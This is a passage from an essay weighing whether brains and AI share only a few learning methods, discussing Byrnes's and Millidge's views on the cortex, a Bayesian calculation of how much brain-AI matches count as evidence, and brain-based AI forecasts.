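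The usual reply is that the real world resembles the second row. Objects persist, nearby pixels tend to match, and causes come before effects, so a learner can do well without handling every conceivable world. Huh and colleagues' view that images and text reflect a shared reality depends on the same idea. The reply rebuts the claim that no general learner is possible, but it doesn't show that only a few are possible. A structured world rules out learners with the wrong assumptions, which could leave one algorithm or many.

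### Borrowed ideas and transformers

Reinforcement learning and convolutional networks both drew on research on animals, which further weakens the case that few practical learning methods exist. This shared origin makes matches between AI and the brain less surprising, and it also biases estimates of how many methods are possible. Engineers who start with ideas from the brain will mostly explore methods similar to the brain's, so their failure to find very different ones is poor evidence that none exist.

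Transformers are the most important exception, because they owe little to neuroscience. Zador expected that a machine would need a brain-like structure to do what people do, and wrote in 2019 that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since made that comparison out of date, using an architecture with no established counterpart in the brain. So there is more than one way to do these tasks, at least at the level of architecture.

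A defender of the few-methods view can argue that architecture is a detail, since transformers still learn by gradient descent. Several designs without standard attention, such as RWKV and Mamba, have come close to transformers of similar size, which suggests that scale and data matter more than the exact architecture. But these networks are all trained by the same method on similar text, so their comparable performance may reflect the limits of that approach. Nobody has put nearly as much money and effort into training a different kind of learner.

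### Is the cortex's algorithm still undiscovered?

In the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes holds that a simple, general learning method exists but that AI has not found it. Like Cannell, Byrnes sees the cortex as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design that nobody adapted to each task, so some algorithm can do all of this.

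Byrnes then argues that nobody knows what that algorithm is. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about the layers of the cortex. With a correct and complete theory, someone could write a program with the abilities of the real cortex, but existing simulations are toy models. Byrnes concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains to be found, and guesses that a machine using it could reach human level after training on about one gaming graphics card.

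The argument shows that AI could be missing something, but not that the missing part is a learning algorithm. People may instead learn quickly because they inherit the right structure from Zador's outer loop. Simulations of the cortex might also be unimpressive because they are small, as neural networks were for decades.

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, takes nearly the opposite view, that machine-learning models have already revealed much about how the cortex works. In one argument, Millidge assumed about 1,000 synapses per neuron and estimated that the brain's main language areas have 400 to 700 billion synapses. The largest language models of 2022 had about as many weights and seemed roughly as good as people at language, so a weight may contribute about as much to language ability as a synapse.

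This is a rough estimate, as Millidge says, and could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The match is weaker for vision. The same method gives the visual cortex 3 to 5 trillion synapses, yet much smaller networks already recognised and generated images well. Millidge suggests that weight sharing makes the networks more efficient, or that the brain solves a harder problem, closer to understanding video. Equal numbers of weights and synapses wouldn't show that networks and the brain learn by the same rule, and Millidge doubts that the brain uses backpropagation.

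The two views differ most over how to explain the brain's efficiency in learning from data. A person who read without a break for 80 years, at 250 words a minute, would read about 10 billion words, while large language models train on trillions. Millidge accepts that the brain probably learns more from each example, and thinks that people may also get better data because they can choose what to look at. Someone with Byrnes's view would naturally see the gap as a sign that the brain uses a different algorithm. If a machine using an ordinary method learned language from only as much speech as a child hears, that would support Millidge's view.

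Byrnes also made claims about the limits of language models, some of which now look wrong. The essay describes existing human knowledge as a natural ceiling for systems that learn mainly by imitating text, and uses the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that stays unsolved despite a large reward. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by the user djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. A model can't find a new proof just by repeating what people already know, so existing knowledge has not been a ceiling, at least in mathematics.

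Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools, like a programming library, and never become autonomous researchers. That also looks doubtful. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks it had given them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is still less than half, and completing short tasks doesn't show that an agent could sustain a research career. Success in mathematics also doesn't settle Byrnes's other test, founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human involvement, which is much longer and messier than a proof.

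This removes one reason for believing the central claim, which was that language models seemed unable to match what a brain can do. The claim could still be true, because a far more efficient algorithm could remain undiscovered even if language models become very capable.

O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, would settle the question by accepting only theories of the cortex that approximate a powerful general learning algorithm known to scale, run on established brain circuits, and explain how every part works. The scaling condition is a sensible way to discard toy theories, but it would exclude the kind of algorithm Byrnes has in mind until engineers had scaled it up. If neuroscientists accept only theories that resemble working AI, every accepted theory will count as a match with AI.

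### How much three matches should count

A small calculation shows how much common origin and selective reporting can matter. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The hypothesis is that evolution and engineers had only a few families of learning method to choose from, and the alternative is that many families would have worked. Suppose a reader starts by giving the hypothesis a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. The reader then hears of three matches in learning: prediction errors in dopamine neurons, replay in the hippocampus, and separate teaching signals for different neurons.

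Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each match:

likelihood ratio = P(match if few methods exist) / P(match if many exist)

Suppose a match has an 80% chance of turning up if few methods exist and a 20% chance if many do. Each independent match then multiplies the odds that few methods exist by 4. Three such matches multiply the odds by 64, from 1/3 to 64/3, which is a probability of 96%.

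Some matches may occur because engineers borrowed the idea from research on animals or brains. If half of their ideas were borrowed, and a borrowed idea has an 80% chance of matching the brain however many other methods exist, then the chance of a match when many methods exist is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The ratio drops to 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and three matches raise the probability that few methods exist only to 58%.

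Finally, suppose that researchers try three techniques for every match that readers hear about, and that the failures go unpublished. What readers learn is that at least one of the three attempts succeeded. The chance of that is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 if few methods exist and 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 if many do:

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio per match | Probability after three matches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent matches, all attempts published | 4 | 96% |
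| Half of the ideas borrowed | 1.6 | 58% |
| Half borrowed, and three attempts per reported match | 1.13 | 33% |

The same three discoveries now raise the reader's estimate only from 25% to 33%. A single match with no borrowing and no hidden failures would raise it from 25% to 57%, about as much as three matches when half of the ideas are borrowed. Different assumptions would give different numbers, but it is fairly robust that one clean case is worth looking for and that adding more cases from the same tradition helps much less.

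The calculation should also include published failures to find a match. With the first set of numbers, a fair search has a 20% chance of finding no match if few methods exist and an 80% chance if many do. A failed search therefore divides the odds that few methods exist by 4, which cancels one clean match. The calculation applies only to the claim that evolution and engineers shared a few families of methods. Even a 96% probability for that claim wouldn't show that present AI already has the brain's main method.

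### Forecasts drawn from the brain

AI forecasters have tried to use the brain's learning rule as evidence about how soon human-level AI would arrive. According to one argument from 2018, the answer depended mainly on whether the brain uses backpropagation. At the time, people outperformed deep learning at many tasks while using little energy and far fewer examples. If the brain did this without backpropagation, the argument went, it must use some other remarkable algorithm that engineers had yet to discover, so human-level AI was probably far off. If the brain did use backpropagation, engineers already had the main ingredient and the rest might come quickly.

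Under this argument, if neurons had no feasible way to evolve backpropagation, its absence from the brain would be little evidence of how good it is. Similarly, the absence of wheels in nature doesn't show that legs are better, because evolution couldn't give animals wheels, which have to be separate from their axles. The test also relied on the assumption that evolution would have adopted backpropagation if it was feasible and the best method available.

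That assumption is too strong, because evolution can keep a workable method through an accident of history or a limit on how brains develop. Critics at the time also objected that the important question was whether the brain uses gradient descent, since backpropagation is only one way to compute a gradient. Asking about gradient descent avoids the focus on one algorithm but creates another problem, because nearly every learner that improves in small steps follows the gradient to some extent. Even proof of backpropagation in the cortex wouldn't have shown that engineers had everything they needed, since the brain might also depend on innate structure or a kind of memory that AI lacks.

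The pessimistic half of the inference is now hard to defend. Neuroscientists still don't know whether the cortex approximates backpropagation, yet AI trained with it can predict the structures of many proteins with near-experimental accuracy, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. If the brain turns out to learn in some other way, that discovery will be important and might help engineers build machines that learn from less data, but AI will have made this progress without it.

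Forecasters now have more direct evidence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its predicted timelines in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.
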